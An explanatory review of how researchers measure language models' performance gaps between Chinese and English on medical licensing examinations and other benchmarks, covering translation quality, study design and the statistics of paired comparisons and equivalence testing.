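# Language Models on Specialist Questions in Chinese and English: Performance Gaps and Equal Reliability

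## What is compared when a model is tested in Chinese and English

A large language model, a computer program that generates text, may answer a specialist question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Since 2023 researchers have measured how often this happens between Chinese and English, mostly with questions from medical licensing examinations, because these have agreed answers. Models learn from plenty of text in both languages, so the difference is often small, and in some tests they score higher in Chinese. The cause of the difference is harder to establish than its size. A model may have learned less in one language, but a poor translation, a small sample or a law that differs between China and the United States can produce the same difference.

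Fang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How does ChatGPT-4 preform on non-English national medical licensing examination?*, give an example from China's examination for doctors: which type of hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen in the tissues) does eating pickled food for a long time tend to cause? In Chinese, the question would read roughly 长期食用腌制食品容易引起哪种类型的缺氧? The correct answer is the type caused by a fault in the blood, because nitrite in the food turns haemoglobin into a form that cannot carry oxygen. The Chinese and English versions form a paired question, which is two versions of one question intended to have the same content and correct answer.

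A model might choose the correct blood type when a question is asked in English and a wrong one when it is asked in Chinese. These two answers form a discordant pair, and the difference affects the model's examination score.

A model might also pick the correct answer in both languages, but explain the role of nitrite in English and offer only something vague in Chinese. Examination scores don't measure this difference, so researchers have to grade the explanations. Tong, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in global health equity*, had three licensed doctors rate GPT-4's answers to 160 examination questions on a five-point scale. The averages were close, at 4.43 in English and 4.34 in Chinese. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, found a wider difference with the older GPT-3.5. They translated 2,070 English health questions, of the kind that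 patients ask, and compared the model's free-text answers with experts' answers. GPT-3.5 gave a less complete or less appropriate answer than the expert 119 times in English and 242 times in Chinese, and it contradicted the expert 11 times in English and 66 times in Chinese. But GPT-3.5 also did the grading. When medical experts checked a sample, their agreement with its labels was about 94% for English but only 78% for Chinese, so the Chinese counts are less reliable.

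Some medical questions have country-specific answers, which are correct under one country's guidelines, laws or statistics and wrong under another's. For example, when a doctor may perform an abortion depends on the country. A model can therefore give two different answers that are both right, or give the same answer for every country and be wrong in some of them. Tong and colleagues traced 5 of GPT-4's 30 errors in Chinese, and 6 of its 22 errors in English, to policies and regulations particular to China. Translating a Chinese examination into English does not change its answer key, so the English answers are still marked according to Chinese law.

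### Languages in the training text

A language model predicts likely next words from the words so far. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of what it can state about haemoglobin comes from passages in that text, so the amount of text in each language matters.

Much of the raw training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 42.1% of its pages are in English and 5.6% in Chinese, while English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's speakers and Chinese speakers 14.3%. Developers select from the archive and add other text, so the balance of languages varies widely between training sets. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that English sources supplied over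 92% of the training text of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. By contrast, *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) describes a corpus with 743 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 555 billion of Chinese.

For most models, only the developer knows how the training text is divided among languages. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two met its standard for disclosing the mix of languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the mix by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages, assuming that the output mirrors the training text. For Meta's Llama 2, whose published breakdown is about 90% English, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 to 0.80. By this estimate, the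 widely used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, learned from a far larger share of English than Common Crawl contains.

When a study attributes a weak Chinese score to a lack of Chinese training text, this is usually a plausible guess that the researchers could not check. In at least two of the early studies, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the reason, which is poor evidence because a model has no reliable access to the records of its own training.

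The overall split is also a poor guide to any particular fact. Some facts appear mostly in one language because the people who need them write in that language. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, point out that teaching materials on traditional East Asian medicine are mostly in the local languages and may not be online. A fact's source language is the language in which a model mainly learned it, and a target language is any other language in which someone asks for it. For example, a model's source language could be English for most of cardiology and Chinese for the rules on practising medicine in China.

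### Benchmarks and the two licensing examinations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. In Tong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got 130 of 160 questions right in Chinese (81.25%) and 138 in English (86.25%). The language gap is the difference between one model's scores on the two versions of the same questions, which here was five percentage points in favour of English.

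Accuracy on multiple-choice questions somewhat overstates a model's ability, because blind guessing among five options scores 20% on average and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Fang and colleagues removed the options from the questions about patient cases and put them to GPT-4 again in Chinese. GPT-4 had scored 70% to 76% across the four units of the examination with the options in place. It scored between 34% and 60% on the case questions without them.

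Most of these studies use the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors in China must pass by law. Its written part has 600 questions worth one point each, in four units of 150, and the pass mark is 360. Nearly all the questions are text-only multiple choice. Some are a single sentence, and others give a patient's history and may follow the case through several linked questions. The subjects include biochemistry, pathology, surgery, paediatrics, preventive medicine, medical ethics and health regulations. Fang and colleagues put the national pass rate in 2022 at 55%; a group of 65 medical students averaged 412.7 points that year.

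The official website does not release the 2022 questions, so researchers use copies that circulate online or come from test-preparation companies. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, they were probably in Chinese, and they would raise its Chinese score for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. Fang et al. and Tong et al. used the 2022 exam because GPT-4's training data then ended in September 2021.

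The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has the same function in the United States. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners run it jointly, in English. Candidates take it in three Steps, usually over several years, starting with basic science and ending with the skills a doctor needs to practise without supervision. The USMLE is not a translation of the Chinese examination. The two overlap heavily in physiology and clinical medicine but hardly at all in law.

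### Three designs

In the paired design, researchers ask one model the same questions in Chinese and English. The model and the content stay fixed, so the difference in score is a language gap. However, one version is nearly always a translation, and translation errors affect the measured gap. The original language, in which the question was first written, therefore matters.

A second design tests several models on one examination in one language. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, for instance, compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on the Chinese licensing examination. The difference between two models' scores on the same questions in the same language is a rival-model gap. A hospital in Shanghai could use this gap to choose a model for similar questions, but the gap cannot show that either model is weaker in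 Chinese than in English, because the test is only in Chinese.

The remaining design compares one model's scores on two national examinations, each in its own language. This requires no translation, but it changes both the language and the content.

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT on Nursing Licensure Examinations*, gave GPT-4 150 practice questions for the US nursing examination and 468 questions from the Chinese one, both in the original language and in a GPT-3.5 translation into the other. Their data show how much results can differ between ways of comparing the two languages.

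| GPT-4's correct answers | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing questions (150) | 133 (88.7%) | 119 (79.3%) |
| Chinese nursing questions (468) | 326 (69.7%) | 330 (70.5%) |

GPT-4 scored 88.7% on the US questions in English and 70.5% on the Chinese questions in Chinese. Most of this 18-point gap must come from the questions themselves, because GPT-4 answered four fewer of the Chinese questions correctly when they were translated into English. The Chinese set may be harder, or may depend more on local practice. The US set also came from a nursing website, because the real US examination adapts to each candidate and has no fixed paper to copy. Language did seem to matter for the US questions, where GPT-4 scored nine points lower in Chinese, although a faulty translation could account for some of that.

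In the same study, GPT-4 got 133 of the US questions right in English, GPT-3.5 got 113 and Google's Bard got 96. The choice of model made more difference in this study than the choice of language.

Liu and colleagues' review of 45 studies of ChatGPT on licensing examinations around the world, up to March 2024, shows the same divergence on a larger scale. GPT-4 averaged 86% on examinations from English-speaking countries and 80% on those from other countries in their original languages, while GPT-3.5 scored 57% and 58%. On these averages, only GPT-4 appears to do worse in other languages. The review's paired comparisons, which use the same questions in the original language and in English translation, show a nearly opposite pattern. Translation into English raised GPT-3.5's score by between 3 and 26 points in four studies, and GPT-4's by between 0.2 and 9 points in seven. The paired comparisons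 are the better guide to the effect of language, although they depend on translation.

Some early papers drew conclusions about the effect of language by comparing scores from two different examinations. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Chinese Postgraduate Examination for Clinical Medicine* compares ChatGPT's 31.5% on open-ended Chinese questions with its score of over 50% on the USMLE, and attributes the difference to the input language. That may be right, but scores from different examinations cannot establish it.

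### The findings of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and tests on Chinese examinations began within months. GPT-3.5 failed the Chinese medical licensing examination for every year from 2017 to 2021, scoring between 51% and 55%. *Performance of ChatGPT on Chinese national medical licensing examinations*, which reports these results, suggests that GPT-3.5 failed because its training text was overwhelmingly English and because medical laws and policies differ between countries. When later tests put the same questions in both languages, models mostly did better in English, though the gap was smaller for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' table includes three studies of the Chinese examination. In the first, translating 100 questions into English raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 56 to 76, but GPT-4's only from 84 to 86. In the second, by Tong and colleagues, GPT-4 answered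 eight more questions correctly in English. In the third, Fang and colleagues found that translating 260 case questions raised GPT-4's correct answers from 197 to 201, and they concluded that translating did not help.

These scores are safe to compare only within a study. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, reviewed 14 studies of Chinese medical examinations and found that five did not disclose the instructions they gave the model and nine did not state where to find the data. Their table lists five scores for GPT-4 on the 2022 licensing examination, all in Chinese, ranging from 69% to 84% depending on whether the researchers used the full paper, a random sample or a hand-picked set. That 15-point spread is wider than any language gap these studies found for GPT-4 on the Chinese examination. Even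 so, by the end of 2024 the usual view was that ChatGPT did better in English. Later work on newer models, including a test on a Taiwanese examination in *Advancing medical AI*, has complicated that view.

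## How translating the questions affects the scores

Translation can make a question harder by making the description of a symptom less clear or garbling an answer option. It may also make a question easier if the Chinese keeps traces of English that a model trained mostly on English can use.

### From one question to a pair

Some questions are faulty before anyone translates them. Yang and colleagues built GlobMed, a collection of medical questions in 20 languages, from 11 existing datasets. They reviewed 49,147 entries by hand and removed 3,222 that were incomplete, disorganised or barely medical. Any faults that remain may or may not carry over into the translation. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found an English science question that said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The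 German translation kept the error. A Chinese translator who corrected it to 类地行星 (terrestrial planets) would have made the Chinese question better than the English one.

The effect of translation also depends on the question's subject. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared translated tests with locally written ones for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The translated tests substituted well for the local ones on material taught in many countries, but less well on local knowledge. By that standard, the question about pickled food and hypoxia should translate well into either language, unlike a question about Chinese hospital regulations.

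A language model now usually does the translation. In GlobMed, software picked out the medical terms and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs. Anthropic's Claude, which medical experts had preferred to Google Translate and DeepL, then drafted a translation, criticised it and rewrote it. Some errors remained. One English question describes a baby with seizures, a small head and a "prominent jaw". The Chinese version describes the jaw only as abnormal (下颌异常). It also changes "seborrheic skin", a finding, to 脂溢性皮炎 (seborrhoeic dermatitis), a diagnosis. The Chinese reference answer still mentions a protruding chin, a detail missing from the Chinese question.

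Answer options need particular care because they are short. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) found grammatical mismatches in tests whose makers had translated the questions and options separately, for example into Ukrainian, and advises translating them together. Chinese has few word endings that could mismatch, but an option translated on its own can still be ambiguous. "Discharge" could become 出院 (leaving hospital) or 分泌物 (fluid from a wound).

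Researchers can check a translation by back-translation, which means translating the Chinese back into English and comparing the result with the original. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, did this for 228 questions from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of a general academic test. They measured the overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1 and rejected the 15 questions that scored below 0.30. In two of the rejects, both on world history, the Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions with the same number, rather than bad translations.

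Back-translation is good at catching blunders like this, but it often misses stiff, literal Chinese because the English comes back correct. It can also flag a good translation when the error was made in translating back into English. A bilingual doctor would notice the stiff Chinese, but having one check the questions is expensive and slow. Automatic checkers can't yet replace human reviewers. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in 225 questions in nine European languages, and the best of the five automatic checkers, GPT-5.2, located 44% of the marked errors.

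Finally, someone has to check that the answer key is still correct after translation. In Thellmann and colleagues' examples, a Slovenian translation changed feet into metres, which invalidated the calculation, and a French one turned a moral "wrong" into *faux*, which means "false". A Chinese translator has to make the same choice between 不道德 (immoral) and 错误 (incorrect). Lin and colleagues found the two mismatched history questions by comparing the letters of the correct answers, but this check would miss about a quarter of cases where the two questions are unrelated, because two four-option questions share a correct letter that often by chance.

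On tests that DeepL had translated into European languages, Thellmann and colleagues linked translation errors to a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after accounting for faults in the English originals and whether the model could answer the English version. The errors lowered scores but had little effect on the models' ranking. If Chinese behaves similarly, a mediocre translation can still give a fair idea of the gap between rival models, but it will misstate the gap between a model's Chinese and English scores.

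### The same questions before and after doctors revise them

*HealMed* (2026), by the HealMed Research Team, directly measures the effect of translation quality. The team took 1,000 English questions from nine medical datasets and prepared them in eight more languages, including Chinese. The Chinese machine translation came from GlobMed. Of the questions, 300 are multiple choice, 300 are about whether one statement follows from another, and 400 require a written answer. Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts contributed over two years.

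Two bilingual experts reviewed every translation. The first rated its accuracy, fluency and completeness out of five and corrected it where necessary. The second rated the machine translation independently, then checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors. The Chinese translations averaged 4.73 for accuracy, 4.98 for completeness and 4.51 for fluency. The fluency rating was the lowest of the eight languages, but different experts rated each language and some may have been stricter. The machine translation apparently left out very little but did not read like the Chinese that doctors write.

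The experts' revisions changed about 5.2% of the Chinese words, but some revisions reflect local habit rather than translation errors. Thai clinicians, for instance, said they keep many English terms because no authoritative Thai translation exists. *HealMed* accepts 多发性硬化症（MS）, the Chinese for multiple sclerosis with its English abbreviation, as ordinary Chinese.

The team kept both versions and ran the same models on each. It tested 14 models on the 600 questions with fixed answers. The English text was the same in both runs, so any change in the English scores was due to chance. That change averaged 0.2 points. For each dataset, the team subtracted the English change from the change in the other languages.

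The clearest Chinese result comes from MedNLI, a set built from the medical histories in hospital notes. A model reads a line from the notes and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. After doctors revised the machine translation, Chinese scores on this set rose by 3.4 points, or about five more correct answers out of 150 for an average model. Testing with the machine translation alone would have overstated the language gap on MedNLI by the same amount. Even with the revised text, the models averaged 6.5 points lower in Chinese than in English across all six fixed-answer sets.

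Applying 3.4 points as a general correction would be a mistake because revision raised scores in some combinations of language and dataset and lowered them in others, and each model answered each question only once. The typical shift was also larger in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (3.8 to 5.8 points) than in Chinese.

Revision lowered the scores for written answers in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and dataset. Five models wrote the answers, and GPT-5.5 graded them from 1 to 5. Scores changed most in Chinese, and the largest single drop was 0.15 points, on Chinese versions of questions that the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

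The *HealMed* team suspects that the grader, GPT-5.5, favours answers worded like a literal translation, so answers in natural Chinese would score lower even when they are medically as good. Alternatively, the doctors may have made the reference answers more precise and therefore harder to match. When the team compared the grader with medical experts on 45 Chinese answers, the grader gave lower scores, averaging 3.92 against the experts' 4.36. This doesn't show that the grader caused the difference, because it may be equally harsh on answers to the machine-translated and the revised questions. To settle the matter, doctors would have to grade answers to both versions without knowing which was which.

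### Inherited cues and distorted meaning

Traces of English in a translated question could work in a model's favour. Translated Chinese often keeps English sentence structure, such as a long string of modifiers where a Chinese writer would start a new sentence. A model that has learned mostly from English might find this easier to follow than natural Chinese. Lin and colleagues set out to separate this benefit from the harm that mistranslation does. For a given model, they write:

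score on translated Chinese − score on natural Chinese = TT + E

TT, the "translation tax", is, despite its name, the gain from inherited English cues. E is the effect of distorted meaning, which is normally a loss. If the cues add three points and the errors subtract five, the translated score is two points too low, but the two effects can't be separated from that score alone. In practice, even the two-point difference can't be measured, because no one has a natural Chinese version of the same questions. Lin and colleagues therefore tried four indirect estimates.

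One test used back-translation, in which three OpenAI models answered the original English questions and versions that had been translated into Chinese and back. If translation removes helpful cues, scores should fall. They fell by 2.2 percentage points across 296 questions from MMMLU and a reading test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that translation itself lowers scores, but it is weak. GPT-5.4-mini often returned an empty answer, probably because it reached its length limit, and without that model the estimate is 1.5 points with an interval that includes zero. A more basic problem is that both versions are in English and translating twice adds errors, so the 2.2-point drop combines the effects of lost cues and lost meaning.

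A second approach tested whether the score changes could be predicted from how recognisable the English traces were in each question. The ratings of these traces came from a single language model and covered 30 questions. Of the 26 questions with complete ratings, 25 showed no change in score, so the result is not evidence for or against a link.

The researchers also compared scores on the Chinese translation of MMMLU with scores on 545 questions that Chinese examiners had written for regional examinations. Alibaba's qwen-max scored 12.5 points lower on the translated questions (72.7% against 85.1%) and DeepSeek's deepseek-chat 7.8 points lower, but a third Chinese-developed model, glm-4.5, scored four points higher. For the three OpenAI models, the difference was under three points and could be due to chance. These results don't establish that translation hides how good Chinese-developed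 models are in Chinese, because the two sets of questions are not matched for topic or difficulty, and the Chinese-developed models may have been trained on more material from Chinese regional examinations.

Only the last estimate kept the content fixed. A language model rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese, and six models answered both versions. Excluding glm-4.5, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points after the rewriting (interval −1.7 to 7.1), whereas they should have fallen if inherited cues were helping. The test therefore does not support the idea that translation inflates Chinese scores. If anything, it suggests that translation lowers them slightly.

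Lin and colleagues put more weight on how the gain was distributed. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese, and fell by 1.5 points on questions that all three had answered correctly in both languages. The researchers infer that a minority of questions contain traces of English that cause models to make mistakes. That may be right, but part of this pattern would appear even if the rewriting did nothing, because when models answer a second time, some of their answers would change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

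Rewriting also introduced faults. One question became unanswerable because the rewrite dropped its list of statements numbered I to III. A second checker raised concerns about "state" and "nation" and about "half-sister" and "step-sister". On the 46 questions that both human checkers approved, the average gain fell to 0.9 points.

Formatting caused at least as much trouble as language. In an early run, the rewritten options had double labels ("A. A." and so on), and Chinese-developed and US-developed models seemed to react differently to natural Chinese. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the extra letters. With the corrected format, glm-4.5 gave a readable answer letter for only 34% of the rewritten questions. Counting unreadable answers as wrong could easily make a formatting problem look like a language gap.

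### Why the original language matters

If translation usually lowers a model's score by a few points, translating a test from English into Chinese lowers the Chinese score and widens the gap in favour of English. Translating the Chinese licensing examination into English lowers the English score instead. GPT-4 still did better in English when Tong and colleagues tested it on that examination, so translation loss probably does not explain their result, unless the translator happened to make some questions clearer.

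GlobMed allows a larger test of this, because four of its datasets were first written in English and two in Spanish. Yang and colleagues ran 56 models on them in 12 languages. On the datasets first written in English, scores were significantly lower in most other languages than in English, even in languages with plenty of training text. Scores in the well-resourced languages differed much less from the Spanish scores on the datasets first written in Spanish.

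One set of gaps is relative to English and the other to Spanish, so the baseline changes along with the original language. This makes it harder to judge whether every language except the original is at a disadvantage, as the gaps seem to suggest. The table gives the average scores of the 12 proprietary models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, in one run of two GlobMed datasets.

| Average accuracy of 12 proprietary models | English | Spanish | Chinese |
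|---|---|---|---|
| US examination questions, first written in English (1,273) | 86.5% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Spanish examination questions, first written in Spanish (125) | 82.8% | 81.2% | 77.1% |

Chinese trails English by 6.5 points on the US questions and by 5.7 on the Spanish questions, where the English is also a translation. For these models, the English lead over Chinese therefore seems to have little to do with the questions having been written in English. Chinese is closer to Spanish than to English on both sets of questions, so much of the narrowing that Yang and colleagues saw may come from measuring against a language in which the models are slightly weaker.

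Translation quality could still explain some of the gap between the Chinese and English scores. The Spanish dataset's creators corrected its English version by hand, while GlobMed's automatic process produced the Chinese version. The Chinese may also have been translated from the English rather than the original Spanish, since *HealMed*, which uses the same Chinese text, treats the English as the source.

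A balanced design would deal with most of these problems. Researchers would take some questions first written in English and some first written in Chinese, and translate each set into the other language by the same method. Let *L* be the advantage of asking in English, and *T* the advantage of an original over a translation. Then:

English score − Chinese score, on questions first written in English = *L* + *T*

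English score − Chinese score, on questions first written in Chinese = *L* − *T*

*L* is half the sum of the two gaps, and *T* is half their difference. The nursing study by Wu and colleagues found gaps of 9.3 points on the US questions and −0.9 on the Chinese ones. This makes *L* about 4.2 points and *T* about 5.1, so more than half of the gap on the US questions arose because the English versions were the originals. In the English and Spanish columns of the GlobMed table, by contrast, *L* is a little under two points and *T* is close to zero. The nursing study used GPT-3.5's translations, which may be why translation lowered scores so much more there.

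The arithmetic assumes that translation lowers scores equally in both directions. *T* also depends on more than translation quality, because a model may know Chinese nursing practice best in Chinese, however good the English version is. Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring models on a machine translation and an expert revision of every question, as *HealMed* did, but with questions from both countries. If *T* shrank as the translations improved, the decrease would be due to translation quality, and the remainder would reflect a better match between the original language and the content. Researchers would also need to exclude questions whose correct answer depends on national rules, and to report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

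## How the gap is calculated and how certain it is

Part of any measured gap is due to chance, even with a perfect translation. Asking different questions, or the same questions again, would give a slightly different gap, so researchers need to estimate how much it could vary.

### Counting discordant pairs

Suppose a model answers 198 paired questions, with these invented results:

| | Right in Chinese | Wrong in Chinese |
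|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 148 | 18 |
| Wrong in English | 12 | 20 |

The model scores 166 in English (83.8%) and 160 in Chinese (80.8%). The 148 questions it gets right in both languages raise both scores equally, and the 20 it gets wrong in both raise neither. The whole difference comes from the 30 discordant pairs:

language gap = (right only in English − right only in Chinese) ÷ number of pairs = (18 − 12) ÷ 198 = 3.0 percentage points

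McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the discordant pairs. If the language made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour English as Chinese, like a coin toss, and 30 pairs would split 15 to 15 on average. The test gives a P value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if that were so. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese and English prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty, uses the usual formula:

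χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. In the example, χ² is 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 and P is about 0.27, so a model with no real gap would produce a split at least this uneven in more than a quarter of such tests. Some researchers subtract one from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), and others calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Either method raises P to about 0.36. With 30 discordant pairs, P falls below the customary 0.05 only if the split is at least 21 to 9, a gap of six points.

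A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. The standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N) ÷ N, where N is the number of pairs. This comes to 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from −2.4 to +8.4 points, so the model could be slightly better in Chinese or much better in English.

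Pairing narrows this interval. If the two scores came from different sets of 198 questions, it would run from −4.5 to +10.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates why with two models. If one scores 60% on last year's exam and the other 50% on this year's, last year's exam may have been easier. A ten-point difference on the same exam is stronger evidence that the first model is better.

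### Equality also needs evidence

The invented results don't show that the model is equally good in both languages, since they are compatible with an eight-point advantage for English. Researchers often report a P value like 0.27 as "no significant difference", which readers easily mistake for evidence of equal performance. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, however large the real gap is.

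To show equality, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would tolerate in either direction, and conclude that the scores are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +7.6 points, so the test does not show equivalence with a margin of either two or five points.

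The number of pairs required depends on the margin and on how often the two versions disagree:

pairs needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × share of discordant pairs ÷ margin²

The 1.645 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance of confirming equality if the real gap is zero. With 15% of pairs discordant, as in the example, confirming equality within two points would take about 3,200 pairs, or more than five complete papers of the Chinese licensing examination. Confirming it within five points would take only about 520. If the real gap were one point, confirming that it was under two points would take about 9,400 pairs.

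*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar formula for models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply. That formula has 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would give about 2,340 pairs in the example. But 0.84 allows a 20% risk of failure at each end of the margin, so the chance of success is about 60% instead of the intended 80%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) shows how these calculations work on real data. The study tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English.

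| Model | Right only in English | Right only in Persian | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 28 | +1.4 (−2.2 to 4.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 29 | +0.2 (−3.2 to 3.7) |
| Grok 4 | 48 | 37 | +2.5 (−1.6 to 6.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 38 | −0.2 (−4.2 to 3.7) |

None of the four gaps was statistically significant. The researchers had also set an equivalence margin of five points, and three of the models passed that test. Grok 4 failed because the 90% interval for its gap reached six points, so the study could not establish either a gap or equivalence for that model.

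How strict an equivalence test is depends on its margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a ten-point margin for logic puzzles in English and Korean, and every model analysed passed on the directly translated puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed despite scoring 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, a gap too large to put down to chance with 2,400 puzzles in each language. A ten-point margin would be hard to defend for medical questions. Researchers seem to rarely set any margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a preset margin.

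### What a single gap can hide

When accuracy is high, a small gap in accuracy can mean a large relative difference in errors. A model that scores 97% in English and 95% in Chinese makes three errors per hundred questions in English and five in Chinese, or two-thirds more. The same two-point gap between 52% and 50% means 48 errors and 50, a difference few users would notice. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 11 models averaged 95.3% in English and 93.8% in Chinese, with 78 errors in English and 102 in Chinese, or 31% more.

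Error ratios are unstable when the counts are small. Five errors against three on a 100-question test gives a P value of at least 0.5, no matter how many errors fall on the same questions. Reporting the counts along with both comparisons is safest.

A test can also be too easy to reveal a gap, which is known as a ceiling effect. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave GPT-6 Sol 172 examination questions in Spanish and English. It got the same 171 questions right in both languages. At least four other models also missed the remaining question, so the answer key may be wrong. With 95% confidence, the gap on similar questions is at most about two percentage points, but this result can't show whether a gap would appear on harder ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 76.9% on 52 difficult case descriptions, but the researchers gave it these only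 in English.

Easy questions also shrink a gap. In the Iranian study, all four models answered 209 of the 433 questions correctly in both languages. Leaving these out would nearly double Grok 4's gap, from 2.5 to 4.9 points, even though the discordant pairs would be the same. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how many easy questions the examiners included. Very hard questions have the same effect. Choi and colleagues' gap analysis excludes three models that solved under 3% of the puzzles.

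The gap can also be near zero when a model often answers correctly in only one language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 75 of the Iranian questions, 37 in one language and 38 in the other, so these almost cancelled out. Across the four models, between 13.6% and 19.6% of the pairs were answered correctly in only one language. For someone who asks a single question, this share matters more than the gap. Singh found the same pattern when comparing compressed models with their originals. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

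Some of these disagreements may not be caused by language. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each model once per language, and a model can give a different answer when asked the same question again in the same language. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The confidence interval from a single run already allows for this randomness, but one run per language is not enough to tell how many of the disagreements would also have appeared between two English runs.

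Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also helps a test detect smaller differences. Wang compared pairs of models on a programming test of 164 problems. With one answer per problem, two models typically had to differ by about eight points for the difference to be significant. With averaging, two to four points were enough.

Averages across models or subjects can hide gaps in opposite directions. Pooling all 618 questions from the nursing study by Wu and colleagues would give GPT-4 a gap of 1.6 points, although its gap was 9.3 points on the US set and −0.9 on the Chinese set. The direction also differed between models in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, where a GPT model scored 1.1 points higher in English on radiation oncology questions and a DeepSeek model scored 4.5 points higher in Chinese.

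Reporting every model separately avoids this problem, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With four models and no real gaps, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 can be as high as 20%. Researchers can compensate with the Holm correction, which raises the P values according to the number of tests. It would raise the DeepSeek model's P value from 0.013 to 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

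### Comparing different examinations

All of these calculations assume that the model answered the same questions in both languages. Some recent studies still compare scores from different examinations, which changes the content along with the language. In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open-weight models. They report that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0% on the USMLE and 52.0% on Chinese medical examinations, and they present this 43-point drop as a sign of weak medical reasoning across languages in a model trained mainly on English.

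Their other results make that explanation doubtful. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba built for both languages, also dropped, from 88.5% to 55.1%. Another Alibaba model, QWQ-32B, scored 82.1% on the USMLE but 32.9% on kidney questions from an American journal. Both sets of questions are in English, yet the 49-point difference is larger than the drop that Bi and colleagues attribute to language. Llama may well be weaker in Chinese, but these scores can't show by how much.

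Adding more questions would not make the Chinese and English examinations equivalent. *OpenMedEval* has 325,647 Chinese questions and 453 English ones, so chance has almost no effect on the overall Chinese score. But the Chinese examinations still differ from the USMLE, since 82 of the 90 sets of Chinese examination questions are for specialist or senior grades rather than for a first licence. The researchers describe their conclusions across languages as indicative.

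The same difficulty affects a smaller study of radiology questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.2 scored 68.1% on 160 Chinese questions and 89.9% on 138 English ones. The Chinese questions came from examinations for senior medical posts, and the English ones mostly from a journal's image quiz and a teaching website. The difference was highly significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect the different sources of the questions rather than their language.

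Combining many studies does not separate the effect of language from that of content either, if each examination comes in only one language. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) pooled 120 results from 41 studies and used meta-regression, which estimates how much the score changes with features of a study, such as the model or the language. After adjusting for the model, scores were 8.0 points lower in Chinese than in English. When they replaced language with examination in the regression, scores were 7.7 points lower on the Chinese licensing examination than on the USMLE.

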